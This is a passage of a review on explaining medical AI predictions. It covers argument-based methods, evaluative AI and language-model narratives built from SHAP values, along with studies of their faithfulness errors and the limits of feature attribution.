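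Factor arguments explain an existing Bayesian network only approximately, but they show the paths through which evidence affects the diagnosis. In Sevilla's example, bronchitis can be linked to shortness of breath directly or through smoking and lung cancer. A SHAP value could show that bronchitis matters, but not which path matters more.

To evaluate the method, Sevilla and colleagues recruited 25 of their professional contacts in computer science and engineering, then dropped four who had misunderstood the task or rushed through it. Each participant saw two ASIA cases with three explanations. The baseline explanation stated how the probability had changed and showed the network before and after. An existing method, incremental explanation, listed the findings that supported the change and those that didn't. All three came with pictures of the network.

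| Result | Baseline | Incremental | Factor arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to follow (1–5) | 3.63 | 2.93 | 3.83 |
| Helped me understand the update (1–5) | 3.24 | 3.15 | 4.1 |
| Votes for best understanding | 9 | 5 | 27 |

The advantage in perceived understanding was statistically significant, but factor arguments were not significantly easier to follow than the baseline. Some participants complained of too much detail. When asked about combining explanations, participants gave 19 of 36 votes to factor arguments with the baseline, which gives the probabilities that the templates leave out. The study did not test whether participants could predict how the network would respond to another finding, so it shows only that they felt they understood. The researchers also recruited no clinicians, although the paper describes the evaluation as in the medical domain.

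### Argument graphs

In factor arguments, all the reasoning follows the probabilities in the network. Argument graphs instead represent disagreement directly. Their basic form, which Phan Minh Dung introduced in 1995, is a set of arguments and a record of which ones attack which. A group of these arguments can be defended if none of its members attack each other and the group attacks every argument that attacks one of its members.

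In the Monopoly case, for example, one argument supports syncope because the blackout came after standing up, and another supports epilepsy because of the first reading of the older EEG. If only one diagnosis can be correct, these arguments attack each other. Either can be defended alone, so a cautious reader would accept neither. The later review of that EEG adds a third argument, which attacks the argument for epilepsy. Nothing attacks the third argument, so the reader accepts it, rejects the argument for epilepsy, and can then accept the argument for syncope.

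Dung's form treats every attack as equally strong and has no separate relation for support. A quantitative version adds support and gives each argument a base score between 0 and 1, which is its strength before the others are considered. Dejl, Williams and Toni (2026), in *Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs*, use this version in a system called ArgEval. It first combines the strengths of all the attackers of an argument into one number, and does the same for the supporters:

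$$v=1-\prod_i(1-v_i)$$

With a combined attack vₐ, a combined support vₛ and a base score v₀, the final strength is

$$\sigma=\begin{cases}v_0-v_0(v_a-v_s)&\text{if }v_a\ge v_s\\v_0+(1-v_0)(v_s-v_a)&\text{if }v_s>v_a\end{cases}$$

Suppose a treatment starts at 0.5 and has one supporting argument with strength 0.8 and one attacking argument with strength 0.6. The support is greater by 0.2, so the treatment's strength rises to 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.60. Adding a second attacking argument with strength 0.6 raises the combined attack to 1 − 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.84, and the treatment's strength falls to 0.48.

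ArgEval recommends treatments for glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour. A language model reads four clinical guidelines, lists the treatments, and writes general arguments for and against each one. It also gives each argument a base score and a condition for applying it, such as a low score on a scale of how well patients can look after themselves. For a new patient, a language model extracts the relevant facts from the case description. ArgEval then removes every argument whose condition isn't met and calculates the strength of each treatment from the remaining arguments.

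ArgEval thus replaces the predictive model. The remaining graph explains the recommendation correctly because the program calculates the recommendation from it, but the graph explains only this last stage. It doesn't explain why the language model gave an argument a base score of 0.7, and if the language model extracts a fact incorrectly, the program will still calculate correctly, but from false information about the patient.

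Dejl and colleagues tested 16 variants of ArgEval, eight with each of two language models, on 360 invented patients and nine treatments. The patients covered every combination of selected values for age, tumour location, a genetic marker, general condition and sex. A cancer specialist reviewed the rules that determined the correct answers. The best variant matched the correct answer in 88.2% of cases, compared with 87.8% and 86.3% when the two language models scored the treatments directly. But the worst variant matched only 44.3%, so the results depend heavily on how the graph is built.

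The match rate is also a lenient measure. A "recommended" treatment counts as correct with a score from 0.5 to 1, "maybe recommended" from 0.25 to 0.75, and "not recommended" from 0 to 0.5. In the better variants, a treatment starts at 0.5 and stays there when no argument applies. If the limits are inclusive, that score is correct for every label. A separate measure of how well the scores ranked the treatments avoids this problem, and the best variant still reached 0.977 out of 1 on it.

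A physician who disagrees with an ArgEval recommendation can change the general graph, which affects every later patient to whom the changed argument applies. Dejl and colleagues tried this with a mediocre variant that had ranked two unsuitable treatments too highly for one patient. They slightly lowered the base scores of arguments for high-dose radiotherapy and raised those of arguments against it. They also clarified the descriptions of two facts that the language model had to extract before surgery could be ruled out. These changes raised the match rate across all patients from 80.1% to 87.8%. But the invented patients differ in only five respects, so a correction for one is likely to suit many others. Real patients vary more, and a change that helps one group could harm another.

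### Argumentation schemes in clinical systems

ArgEval can also use an argumentation scheme to guide the language model as it writes the arguments. The scheme's general rule is that an intervention should be recommended if it has a net medical benefit and is at least as suitable as the alternatives that would exclude it. Three critical questions show where an argument for a treatment could fail:

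- Is the patient free of contraindications?
- Do the guidelines establish a net benefit for this patient?
- Is there no incompatible alternative with a better balance of benefit and risk?

An argument that a patient is too frail for high-dose radiotherapy attacks the recommendation through the first question, and an argument for a lower dose attacks it through the third. Adding the scheme raised the match rate in six of eight otherwise identical pairs of variants. In one of the other two pairs, it lowered the rate from 84.9% to 70.1%. The questions can direct attention to missing considerations, but they don't ensure that the language model answers them correctly or scores the answers sensibly.

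A similar scheme could improve the blackout templates without replacing the network. One critical question for an argument from sign is whether another condition explains the sign equally well. The weight of evidence quantifies this for each rival diagnosis, and a template could print the rival for which it least favours the predicted diagnosis.

### Evidence for the physician's own hypotheses

All these methods can still start from the program's preferred diagnosis. Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, proposes that a decision-support tool should often show the evidence for and against a hypothesis the user chooses, instead of giving a recommendation. Miller calls this evaluative AI.

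His example is a tool for diagnosing skin lesions. It highlights three of seven possible diagnoses as plausible without ranking them. If the physician selects basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer, the tool lists the lesion's location, colour, scarring and occasional bleeding as evidence for it, and asymmetry, itching and a recent change of colour as evidence against it. The physician can then examine another diagnosis in the same way. *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) describes a working tool of this kind, which uses the weight of evidence to assess features of skin images.

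Miller argues that a recommendation can make people fixate on one answer, and that the usual explanations make this worse by giving reasons only for that answer. He cites a study of trainee anaesthetists in which the best performers formed an early hypothesis and then looked for evidence against it. Those who kept an open mind about every possibility did not do much better than those who fixated on one. Evaluative AI should therefore let physicians form hypotheses and help test them.

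The proposal concerns how a tool presents its results, so the tool can use an existing model and that model's weights of evidence or feature attributions. Miller admits that people who ignore explanations may also ignore evidence, and that examining several hypotheses takes more effort. He recommends the approach for important, infrequent decisions that people have time to consider.

*Towards the New XAI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) compared three ways of presenting evidence in two experiments with members of the public, who judged whether a house would have a low, medium or high price. One group saw the model's prediction and the weight of evidence for it. A second group saw the same evidence without the prediction. A third group saw the evidence for and against all three prices, also without the prediction. The third group judged prices more accurately than the other two. Their answers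 matched the model's wrong predictions less often than those of the group that saw the predictions, but they also matched its correct predictions slightly less often.

Kornowicz (2024), in *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*, found no such benefit. Participants used 20 characteristics to estimate how likely each of four people was to earn more than the median income. One group worked without help. Others saw a recommendation, the evidence for and against a high income, or both. The evidence consisted of SHAP values, shown as bars and described in words. In the group meant to represent Miller's proposal, participants had to click a button to see each kind of evidence. This group did not make significantly better estimates, and participants engaged only superficially with the evidence.

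The studies differ in ways that could explain the results. Le and colleagues displayed evidence by default, whereas Kornowicz showed it only when participants asked. Kornowicz's task also had only two possible answers, so evidence for one was evidence against the other, and the display added little to an ordinary SHAP chart. Le and colleagues' task had three possible house prices, so participants could see that a feature ruled out a low price without favouring a high one over a medium one. A differential diagnosis is more like the house-price task, but estimating house prices requires no medical knowledge, and neither study involved physicians. A later section covers a trial of a differential-diagnosis format with clinical users.

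Hiding the recommendation may also have less effect than Miller hopes. In the house-price data, the three classes were equally common, so anyone could work out the model's prediction by adding up the bars for each price and choosing the one with the largest total weight. A physician who saw six findings for syncope and one for epilepsy could easily guess which diagnosis the model predicted.

### Questioning a reason

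Evaluative AI lets a physician choose the hypothesis, but the physician may also want to dispute a particular reason. Dialogue systems provide rules for this. *An Explanation-oriented Inquiry Dialogue Game for Expert Collaborative Recommendations* (Shaheen, Budzynska and Sierra, 2025) presents such a system for discussions among medical experts, who may be people or programs. Participants ask for an explanation when they accept a claim but don't understand why it is true, for a justification when they don't accept it, and for clarification when they don't understand a term.

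In an invented example, three experts discuss a 48-year-old woman with fatigue, constipation, weight gain, drowsiness and dry skin. A psychologist suggests depression and, when the general practitioner asks why, replies that the symptoms are typical. An endocrinologist objects that the patient has no headache or back pain, and argues for an underactive thyroid because of her dry skin and a family history of autoimmune disease. The psychologist concedes the point and proposes thyroid tests. The system uses this discussion, instead of a single predictive model, to produce the recommendation. The record of the discussion serves as the explanation, but it includes only the reasons that participants chose to give.

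Shaheen and colleagues built a prototype and concluded from an early user study that it met medical experts' needs for collaboration. They also describe CONSULT, a system that helps patients with several conditions manage their treatment. It uses arguments to resolve conflicts between health records, sensor readings, clinicians' input and treatment guidelines. Patients can discuss its recommendations with the system.

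*ASCODI* (Battefeld, Liedeker and colleagues, 2024) describes a system for diagnosing blackouts in which neurologists collect findings, propose diagnoses and link each finding to the diagnoses it supports or opposes. The system calculates its own probabilities with a Bayesian network based on Wardrope's questionnaires and the outpatient letters from Bochum. Arrows show where its ranking differs from the physician's. The physician can ask why the system rates a diagnosis as less likely, or which finding would make a diagnosis less likely. If the physician is about to settle on epilepsy without considering a psychogenic seizure, the system displays a warning and suggests asking about the patient's psychological history.

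ASCODI explains its own network and leaves the diagnosis to the physician. Its answer to a "why" question depends on how relevant the possible diagnoses are to the findings and on how much of the important information the physician has collected. Battefeld and colleagues had not finished or evaluated the system when they described it, so they could not show whether physicians would use the questions or change their minds because of the answers.

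Feustel, Schindler and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Deeper Understanding*, tested a dialogue system with 80 members of the public. The system explained a random forest's predictions about diabetes or credit. It first used SHAP values to name the most influential feature, then offered further reasons why that feature mattered. These reasons came from graphs of supporting and attacking arguments, which the researchers had assembled from websites and from texts written by language models. The arguments were about diabetes or credit in general, so only the SHAP values described the random forest.

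Half of the participants used a model that the researchers had trained on reversed labels, so its predictions were systematically wrong. Feustel and colleagues expected the arguments to expose the errors, but participants who used the wrong credit model agreed with its decisions more in conversations that included the arguments (an average of 4.15 out of 5) than in those that didn't (3.30). For the wrong diabetes model, the averages were almost identical, at 3.12 and 3.13. The comparison is not fully randomised, because it depends on whether participants asked for the arguments when they were available. People who were already inclined to accept the decision may have been more interested in hearing the reasons. Also, only 13 of the 40 conversations about the wrong credit model included the arguments.

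The design of the arguments could also explain why they failed to expose the errors. Each graph starts from a claim that a feature is relevant to the outcome, such as that savings matter for getting credit. That claim is still true when a model wrongly treats high savings as a reason to refuse a loan. To reveal the mistake, the argument would have to show whether the model counted high savings for or against the applicant and compare this with what the outside knowledge supports.

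## What changes when a language model writes the argument?

Feustel and colleagues stored their general arguments about diabetes and credit in graphs, which a developer could inspect before anyone used the system. A language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to continue a passage, can supply such arguments as it writes the explanation. Developers then don't have to prepare a sentence for every kind of finding, but they can't know beforehand what the text will contain.

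In the usual pipeline, a model makes a prediction from the patient's data, and an attribution method such as SHAP gives each feature a number. A program then puts the prediction, the feature values and the largest attributions into the language model's prompt. The language model has no access to the prediction model's calculation, so it can only reword the explanation in the prompt or add to it.

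### The first SHAP stories

*Tell Me a Story! Narrative-Driven XAI with Large Language Models* (Martens, Hinns and colleagues, 2023) introduced this approach with GPT-4 (XAI stands for explainable AI). The prompt describes the data, explains how SHAP works, and gives the prediction and whether it was correct. It also includes a table of every feature with its value and SHAP value. GPT-4 has to write a plausible, fluent story of at most eight sentences about why the predictive model could have made the prediction, using only the features with the largest absolute SHAP values.

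For counterfactuals, the researchers used pictures that an image model had misclassified. A program blurred one part of a picture at a time and recorded which change altered the classification. In one picture, the model had misclassified a lighthouse as a missile, and blurring a cloud changed the result. GPT-4 wrote that the cloud might resemble the trail of a missile launch. The counterfactual shows that the cloud affected the classification, but the resemblance to a trail is GPT-4's guess about why.

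Members of the public found the SHAP stories convincing in 93.2% of their judgements, and data scientists in 77.8%. The picture study suggests that a story can convince people even when GPT-4 has no information about why the model made its prediction. Participants wrote their own explanation of each error and then compared it with GPT-4's. They rated GPT-4's explanation at least as convincing as their own 75.4% of the time when GPT-4 had the counterfactual, and 66.8% of the time when it didn't.

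Another survey tested whether stories helped 68 people understand predictions about loan applicants. With a story, 83.8% chose the correct summary of the model's reasons, compared with 33.8% with a SHAP chart. The advantage was smaller for a question about changing two features (64.7% against 48.5%), and there was no significant difference on a third question. Each question concerned a different applicant, so some predictions may have been easier to understand than others.

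### A report on a heartbeat

In *Lightweight and interpretable edge intelligence AI with intrusion detection*, Khalid, Hussain and colleagues (2026) applied the pipeline to heart rhythm and called it SHAP-LLM. Their system divides an ECG from a wearable device into single heartbeats and calculates 40 features for each, such as the duration of the QRS complex, the spike that appears when the ventricles (the heart's main pumping chambers) activate. A model built from many decision trees then labels each beat normal or anomalous.

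The prompt for the language model contains:

- the predicted label and the model's confidence
- the starting value from which SHAP measures
- the three to five features with the largest absolute SHAP values, each with its name, measured value, SHAP value and direction.

The prompt also sets the order of the text: the decision, the ranked features, a short clinical interpretation, and cautions. It includes instructions to use only the evidence provided and not to add unsupported diagnoses.

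In one example, the model labels a beat "ANOMALY" with 92% confidence. The QRS complex lasts 162 milliseconds (anything over 120 is typically abnormal), and the T wave that follows it is inverted. The generated text correctly lists these two features as the main reasons for the label, then describes them as strong indicators of a premature ventricular contraction (PVC), an early extra beat that starts in the ventricles.

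The stated prediction was only that the beat was anomalous, so that diagnosis goes further. It was probably correct, since Khalid and colleagues present the beat as an example of a PVC. But they also mention that a bundle branch block, a fault in the heart's electrical conduction, can cause a wide QRS complex. They describe a pause after the early beat as a hallmark of a PVC, and the quoted sentence doesn't mention one. The language model's explanation of the alarm became an argument for a PVC that didn't rule out bundle branch block, an obvious alternative.

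Khalid and colleagues showed 12 cardiologists reports on normal and abnormal beats. Eleven agreed that the reports increased their trust in the prediction, ten found the explanation of the abnormal beat clear, and nine would be comfortable using the system as a diagnostic aid. With so few participants, the 95% confidence interval for the last result runs from 43% to 95%.

A survey like this can show that specialists find the reports readable and medically sensible, but reader ratings can't measure faithfulness. The survey also can't show that the language model improved anything, because nobody rated the prediction alone or with only a SHAP chart. Khalid and colleagues don't mention including any wrong predictions, so the increased trust might extend to those too. They describe the survey as formative feedback, not clinical validation.

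Seven cardiologists also agreed that the reports provided new clinical insights. Those insights could have come from the language model's medical knowledge rather than from anything the ECG model had learned.

### Scoring a text against its attributions

Ichmoukhamedov, Hinns and Martens (2024), in *How good is my story?*, developed an automatic way to check such texts. A second language model reads the finished text without seeing the SHAP values. For each feature, it extracts the rank the text implies, the sign (whether the feature raised or lowered the prediction) and any value mentioned. A program compares these entries with the original table and calculates a separate accuracy for rank, sign and value:

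$$\text{accuracy}=\frac{\text{number of correct entries}}{\text{number of entries found in the text}}$$

In an invented example, a wide QRS complex has an attribution of +0.5, an inverted T wave +0.3 and a regular rhythm −0.2. The text reads, "The beat is anomalous mainly because of the inverted T wave, then the wide QRS complex and the irregular rhythm." The text swaps the first two features, so rank accuracy is 1/3. It also gives the rhythm the wrong value and presents it as a reason for the anomaly, so value accuracy and sign accuracy are both 2/3.

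In a small test, the extraction flagged all 60 texts written from scrambled SHAP tables and wrongly flagged only one of 53 correct texts written by people. The researchers then scored four language models from 2024, including GPT-4o. Sign accuracy was between 96% and nearly 100%, about the same as in texts the researchers wrote themselves. Rank accuracy was lower, at 82% to 98%, and fell to between 64% and 80% when a short prompt replaced the detailed instructions.

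The models reported the signs of attributions much less accurately when the attributions contradicted common sense. Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues reversed the sign of every attribution before putting it into the prompt, so that scoring goals, for example, appeared to lower a football team's chance of an award. In the models' texts, 15% to 31% of the signs were the original, sensible ones instead of the reversed ones the models were given, compared with about 4% expected from their usual errors.

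Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026) report more recent error rates in *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*. They prompted five language models to explain 400 unfavourable decisions about credit, promotion, remedial classes and law-school admission. Each prompt listed the three features with the largest SHAP values.

| Language model | Sign accuracy | Rank accuracy | Value accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
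| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.6% | 92.4% | 98.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 94.4% | 90.6% | 99.8% |
| Mistral Large | 89.7% | 80.5% | 95.0% |
| Ministral 14B | 76.2% | 72.8% | 92.9% |
| GPT-4o mini | 71.2% | 72.5% | 95.5% |

With three features per text, a sign accuracy of 98.6% means that up to about 4% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's texts had a wrong sign. The comparison doesn't include the newest models of late 2026, which may do better. The results for the two small models at the bottom still matter, because a hospital may prefer a small model it can run on its own computers without sending patient data to another company.

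In 86% of the sign errors, the text turned a feature that had counted in the person's favour into a reason for the unfavourable decision. Van den Bulck and colleagues call such statements "plausible falsehoods". For example, having one to five years of work experience always lowered the predicted chance that an employee would leave, but GPT-4o mini reversed this effect in 37 of 39 texts. In a third of the school cases, all three top features pointed towards passing. In these cases, two models invented risks and wrote that students who had never failed a class had faced challenges in the past.

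None of these cases is medical, but medical models also produce counterintuitive attributions. In the QCancer example, a BMI above 30 lowered the predicted cancer risk. A language model might write instead that obesity raised the patient's risk, and a physician would see nothing unusual.

### Can a program correct the errors?

A system can use the same scores to correct a text before anyone reads it. *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (He and Martens, 2026) started with 100 texts based on SHAP values. Thirty-one of them contained at least one error, including 13 of the 40 about diabetes or stroke (20 each). The researchers had chosen the worst of four sets of texts to leave room for improvement.

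In the simplest version, a language model extracts the ranks, signs and values, a program lists the mismatches, and the language model rewrites the text. After two revisions with Claude Sonnet 4.5, only three texts still counted as faulty. That number dropped to one when the study's five language models extracted these entries independently and decided by majority vote.

He and Martens also tried adding a language model that suggested how to make the text flow better. With this model added, 28 texts still had errors after two revisions, and rank accuracy fell from 90.5% to 86.0%. Some of its suggestions grouped similar features, which broke the order of importance. Others reversed a feature's influence to fit common sense.

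Zytek, Pido and colleagues (2024), in *Explingo*, found a similar conflict between style and accuracy. One part of their system writes texts from SHAP values and another grades the texts, both using GPT-4o. Users can supply a few hand-written examples of the style they prefer. Without examples, the texts received full marks for accuracy. With one example, the average accuracy score fell to 82% of the maximum, and with five it fell to 78%, while the style score rose from 2.5 to 3.6 out of 4.

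Part of the drop may come from the grader's mistakes. It had agreed with human judgements on 96% of 50 test texts, but it later gave every text in one set about infected PDF files a zero for accuracy. Those texts used phrases such as "the larger file size", and the grader had no information about typical sizes. Medical texts often make such comparisons, as in "high blood pressure", so both the writer and the grader need averages or normal ranges.

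### What the language model adds

Even a text with perfect scores for sign, rank and value can contain claims that come from neither the prediction model nor the attributions. In an example from He and Martens, a model predicts whether a football team will include the player of the match. The team committed 22 fouls, which lowered the prediction according to SHAP. The generated text reports this correctly, then adds that the fouls probably reflect a lack of discipline that disrupted the team's rhythm. The data contain the number of fouls but nothing about discipline or rhythm.

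In another revision of the same text, Claude Sonnet 4.5 made the ranking of the features clearer, which made the text easier to score as faithful. But it also expanded the invented explanation by adding that the fouls might have created an unfavourable impression.

A language model can give the same explanation whether or not the predictive model uses the feature it mentions. Martens and colleagues used a model that predicts whether students will fail mathematics, with health as one of its inputs. GPT-4 wrote that a student's poor health could be affecting "their ability to focus on academics". Van den Bulck and colleagues left health out of their school model and stated this in the prompt, but GPT-4o mini still wrote to a student that very bad health can affect "your ability to focus". When the researchers changed students' recorded health to "bad", the share of texts mentioning health rose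 from 2% to 44%.

If the prompt includes the whole patient record, the language model might cite a patient's smoking because smoking is medically relevant, even if the prediction model never received that information.

Merging reasons makes a text read more naturally, but it can obscure how each feature affected the prediction. In the story about the mathematics student, GPT-4 combined a journey to school of less than 15 minutes with extra paid classes, and wrote that both suggested an effort to improve. A short journey isn't evidence of effort, and the sentence doesn't show how much either feature contributed. Five of the data scientists whom Martens and colleagues surveyed objected that the stories relied on assumptions that were not necessarily correct.

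Ichmoukhamedov and colleagues call such additions assumptions and exclude them from the faithfulness scores. They tried to detect unreasonable ones by measuring perplexity, which is high when a language model assigns a sentence low probability. This worked for isolated sentences that people had altered to sound wrong, but not for assumptions taken from texts with reversed signs, probably because the language models that wrote those texts had made even the wrong claims sound natural.

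Added background can still be useful. A cardiologist knows why a wide QRS complex matters, but a general practitioner may need it explained. *NEURON* compared raw SHAP output with text that a language model wrote from that output and from reference material retrieved from outside the prediction model. The text scored 0.807 out of 1 on criteria meant to reflect human judgement, and the SHAP output scored 0.558. The features mentioned in the text accounted for 94.2% of the total absolute SHAP values, but that figure doesn't measure what the language model added.

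A language model can rely less on guesses about the prediction model when the prompt contains more information about it. *From Feature Importance to Natural Language Explanations Using LLMs with RAG* (Tekkesinoglu and Kunze, 2024) explains a model that classifies street scenes. The prompt includes the effect of removing each object and the probabilities of alternative classes. In one picture, the probability of "parking lot" falls from 52% to 17% when the cars are removed. A diagnostic prompt could likewise include the probability of each disease with one finding removed.

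### Arguing from the case instead of the model

A second family of methods draws mainly on medical knowledge and doesn't use a prediction model. ANTIDOTE, a European research project on argument-based explanations in medicine, worked with cases from the exams that Spanish doctors take before specialist training. Physicians had explained why one answer to each case was right and the others wrong. *CasiMedicos-Arg* (Sviridova, Yeginbergen and colleagues, 2024) labels the claims and premises in the explanations of 558 cases and shows which ones support or attack each other. Researchers can use these labels to train programs to recognise medical arguments.

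*Natural Language Explanatory Arguments for Correct and Incorrect Diagnoses of Clinical Cases* (2023), by Elena Cabrio, Serena Villata and their colleagues, describes a program that generates explanations of correct and incorrect diagnoses. They extended it in *Explanatory argumentation in natural language for correct and incorrect medical diagnoses* (2024). The program starts with an exam case, the correct diagnosis and the incorrect ones. A language model trained to recognise medical terms finds the symptoms in the text, and the program matches them with a medical ontology, a structured database that links diseases to their symptoms. The 2024 version also compares test results with normal ranges.

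The final sentences come from fixed patterns. For the correct diagnosis, they list the patient's symptoms that the ontology links to the disease, and for an incorrect one, they list typical symptoms the patient doesn't have. The researchers annotated 314 cases to develop and test the method, which found and matched relevant symptoms better than the standard methods they compared it with.

This output justifies a diagnosis but can't explain how a model reached it, because the program receives the diagnosis as part of its input. If a separate model had reached the same diagnosis from the patient's ID number, the program would print the same reasons. A justification suits the program's intended purpose of helping trainee doctors learn to explain their diagnoses.

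The justification can also be weak, because a symptom that is common in one disease may be just as common in competing diagnoses, and a symptom that seems absent may not have been mentioned.

Language models can also explain their own answers. *T-FIX* (2025) scores such explanations in seven fields, including medicine, using criteria developed with specialists. A high score means the explanation uses considerations an expert would recognise, so the score is closer to a measure of plausibility than of faithfulness.

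### Templates and language models compared

Cabrio, Villata and colleagues use a language model to find the reasons and a template to express them, while in the SHAP pipelines the language model generates the wording. This difference affects how much developers can control the text and how they can check it.

| | Template | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Only the slots change | Instructions limit the content but don't guarantee it |
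| Variety | Needs new rules for each new kind of sentence | Adapts wording and detail to the case and reader |
| Checking | Developers can check the rules once, then the data that fill the slots | Every text needs checking, including any medical claims it adds |

Templates can also mislead. The QCancer text labelled percentage points as percentages, and the blackout system replaced influential features without telling the reader. But these faults come from rules, which a developer can find and correct for every patient at once. A language model's errors depend on the case, so a developer who tests it only on patients with medically expected attributions could miss most of them.

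Varied wording also makes automatic checks harder. In one text that He and Martens examined, the features appeared in the correct order, but the text introduced the least important one with "most critically", so its rank was unclear. A template could avoid this by numbering the features.

Zytek and colleagues suggest showing the original chart whenever a generated text scores too low. A template sentence could also serve as the fallback. Or a template could always state the prediction and its attributions, and the language model could add medical background in a separate, labelled paragraph. A physician reading about the abnormal heartbeat would then know that the anomaly came from the ECG model and the suggestion of a PVC came from the language model.

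## Are the arguments faithful to the model?

Separating the model's reasons from added medical background, as suggested for the heartbeat report, helps a physician only if those reasons are the ones behind the model's prediction. Errors can occur when an attribution method calculates its scores, when the system chooses which features to name, when a template turns them into a sentence, and when the physician draws conclusions from that sentence.

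### Unstable and conflicting attributions

LIME makes its altered copies of a patient at random, so two runs on the same patient and model give slightly different weights. This matters most when features are nearly tied. Suppose, with invented numbers, that limp limbs rank second with a weight of 0.15 and a pale face ranks third with 0.14. If each weight has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.02, the two swap places in about 36% of runs. A template that names the top two features would then print a different reason for the same prediction. Making four times as many copies would halve the error, but the features would still swap in 24% of runs. Liedeker and colleagues don't report how many copies they used or whether they ran LIME more than once.

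Exact SHAP values involve no chance, but they depend on how the program represents missing features. Suppose a model returns 1 if a patient turned pale and 0 otherwise, and ignores sweating. Half of the patients in the data turned pale, and the same patients also sweated. For a patient with both signs, the program can fill in a missing value in two ways:

| Source of the missing values | SHAP value of pallor | SHAP value of sweating |
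|---|---|---|
| All patients (marginal version) | 0.50 | 0 |
| Only patients who share the known values (conditional version) | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The conditional version gives sweating half the credit because pallor can be inferred from it. The argument "because the patient sweated" would then misdescribe the model's calculation. The marginal version avoids this error, but it runs the model on patients who sweated without turning pale, a combination that never occurs in the data. If a model uses both signs, its output for such patients may be meaningless.

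According to *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (2026), the original SHAP paper used the conditional version, while the most common software uses the marginal one. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026) compared eight versions under identical conditions. Replacing every left-out feature with zero produced different feature rankings from the versions that draw values from real data. A text that mentions only "SHAP values" therefore omits which version was used, even though that choice can change the reasons given.

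Correlated features can make a feature ranking unreliable even when the attributions are calculated exactly. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) reports that the feature SHAP ranks highest is unstable in 68% of 77 public data sets. It also proves that no ranking based on a single model can be faithful, stable and complete when features are strongly correlated. If two findings nearly always occur together, one model may rely mainly on the first and an equally accurate model on the second. A faithful ranking has to differ between these models, so a ranking that is the same for both must be wrong about at least one. The paper doesn't attribute this to an error in SHAP, which correctly calculates each model's Shapley values.

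Explanation methods can also disagree about the same prediction. *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts* (Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues, 2026) gives examples from a tool that warns intensive-care staff up to eight hours before a patient deteriorates. For one correct alert, two methods each listed three main factors. One method ranked first the vital sign that later set off the hospital's alarm, but the other didn't list it. For a second patient, both methods listed the vital sign but ranked it differently.

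Rahman and colleagues treat an explanation's match with the alarm as a sign that the explanation is correct. But the match only shows what went wrong with the patient, and the model may have used something else to predict it. A model could correctly predict a drop in blood pressure from other measurements, and a faithful explanation would then cite those measurements.

### What an attribution can establish

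Suppose a model predicts heart disease from blood pressure alone. It gives one patient a risk of 30%, which is also its average over all patients. With only one feature, the SHAP value is the patient's predicted risk minus the average, so blood pressure gets zero. It gets zero whether the patient's predicted risk would rise, fall or stay the same if their pressure were slightly higher, because the average depends mostly on people whose pressure is quite different.

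Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved this weakness formally in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*. Their theorem covers methods, including SHAP, whose attributions add up to the difference from the baseline and which treat features separately when they don't interact. Someone who sees only these attributions may need to decide whether a model's output rises or falls with a feature near a particular patient. If the model could be any member of a flexible family, such as neural networks, no decision rule is sure to do better than guessing. In the worst case, a rule is no more likely to report a falling output when the output does fall than when it doesn't.

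The theorem rules out a guarantee, but attributions might still work for the models people train in practice. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten neural networks on each of eight data sets, none of them clinical. They varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and checked whether attributions could predict the direction of the effect or whether it would be unusually large. SHAP was close to guessing in almost every comparison. LIME did much better on some of the tabular data, but not consistently, and every method was close to guessing on images.

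These results don't apply equally to all the systems in earlier sections. The blackout network uses LIME, which the theorem doesn't cover, and the findings it uses are only present or absent, while the proof needs features with more than a few values. The theorem also doesn't apply to linear models, where attributions recover each feature's effect exactly. The results are more relevant when a flexible model uses laboratory values and a reader takes "albumin raised the risk" to mean that more albumin would raise it further.

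Bilodeau and colleagues suggest answering such questions by changing the feature and running the model again. They calculate how many runs are needed to detect a change of more than 1% in the output when features vary by 5%, assuming a limit on how steeply the output can change. For ten features, about 20,000 runs give a more than 90% chance of detecting such a change. For a single feature, their formula gives a 92% chance with five runs. For a finding that is either present or absent, one extra run gives an exact answer.

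Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) raise a different objection in *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI*. They argue that Shapley values can give irrelevant features more weight than relevant ones. A feature is relevant if its value belongs to at least one minimal group of feature values that guarantees the prediction, whatever the other features are. A group is minimal if removing any one value would break that guarantee.

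One of their examples is a published clinical decision tree with nine features, including neck stiffness, vomiting and petechiae (tiny spots of bleeding under the skin). The patient is over five years old, lives in a rural area, and has neither petechiae nor vomiting. Age and home area together guarantee the prediction, as do age and the absence of vomiting. Petechiae are irrelevant in this sense, yet their absence has a Shapley value of −0.143, larger in magnitude than the 0.045 each for home area and vomiting. An irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one in 151 of 768 cases (19.7%).

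We can learn little about real patients from that percentage, because Huang and Marques-Silva counted all 768 possible combinations of the nine features as equally likely, although some may never occur. The negative value for petechiae also has a sensible meaning. Their absence lowers the tree's output when averaged over the other features, so it usually counts against the prediction. But this doesn't show that their absence made a difference for this patient. Huang and Marques-Silva consider the defence that the two measures capture different kinds of importance, and reply that they can't see any meaning of the values that wouldn't mislead decision-makers.

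In their most striking example, one feature alone fixes the predicted class but has a Shapley value of zero. That example averages class numbers as if they were quantities, which would make no sense if the classes were syncope, epilepsy and psychogenic seizures. However, Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) prove in *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* that misleading values also occur in models with yes-or-no outputs, for any number of features above two or three. The proof shows that such models exist, but not how often training produces one.

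The same researchers later proposed a remedy in *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2024), which keeps Shapley's formula but replaces the model's average output with a different quantity. If a group of features scores 1 when it guarantees the prediction and 0 otherwise, then in the petechiae case age receives 2/3, home area and vomiting 1/6 each, and petechiae zero. These values show which features settle the prediction, but they leave out that petechiae usually count against it, which a physician weighing several diagnoses may want to know.

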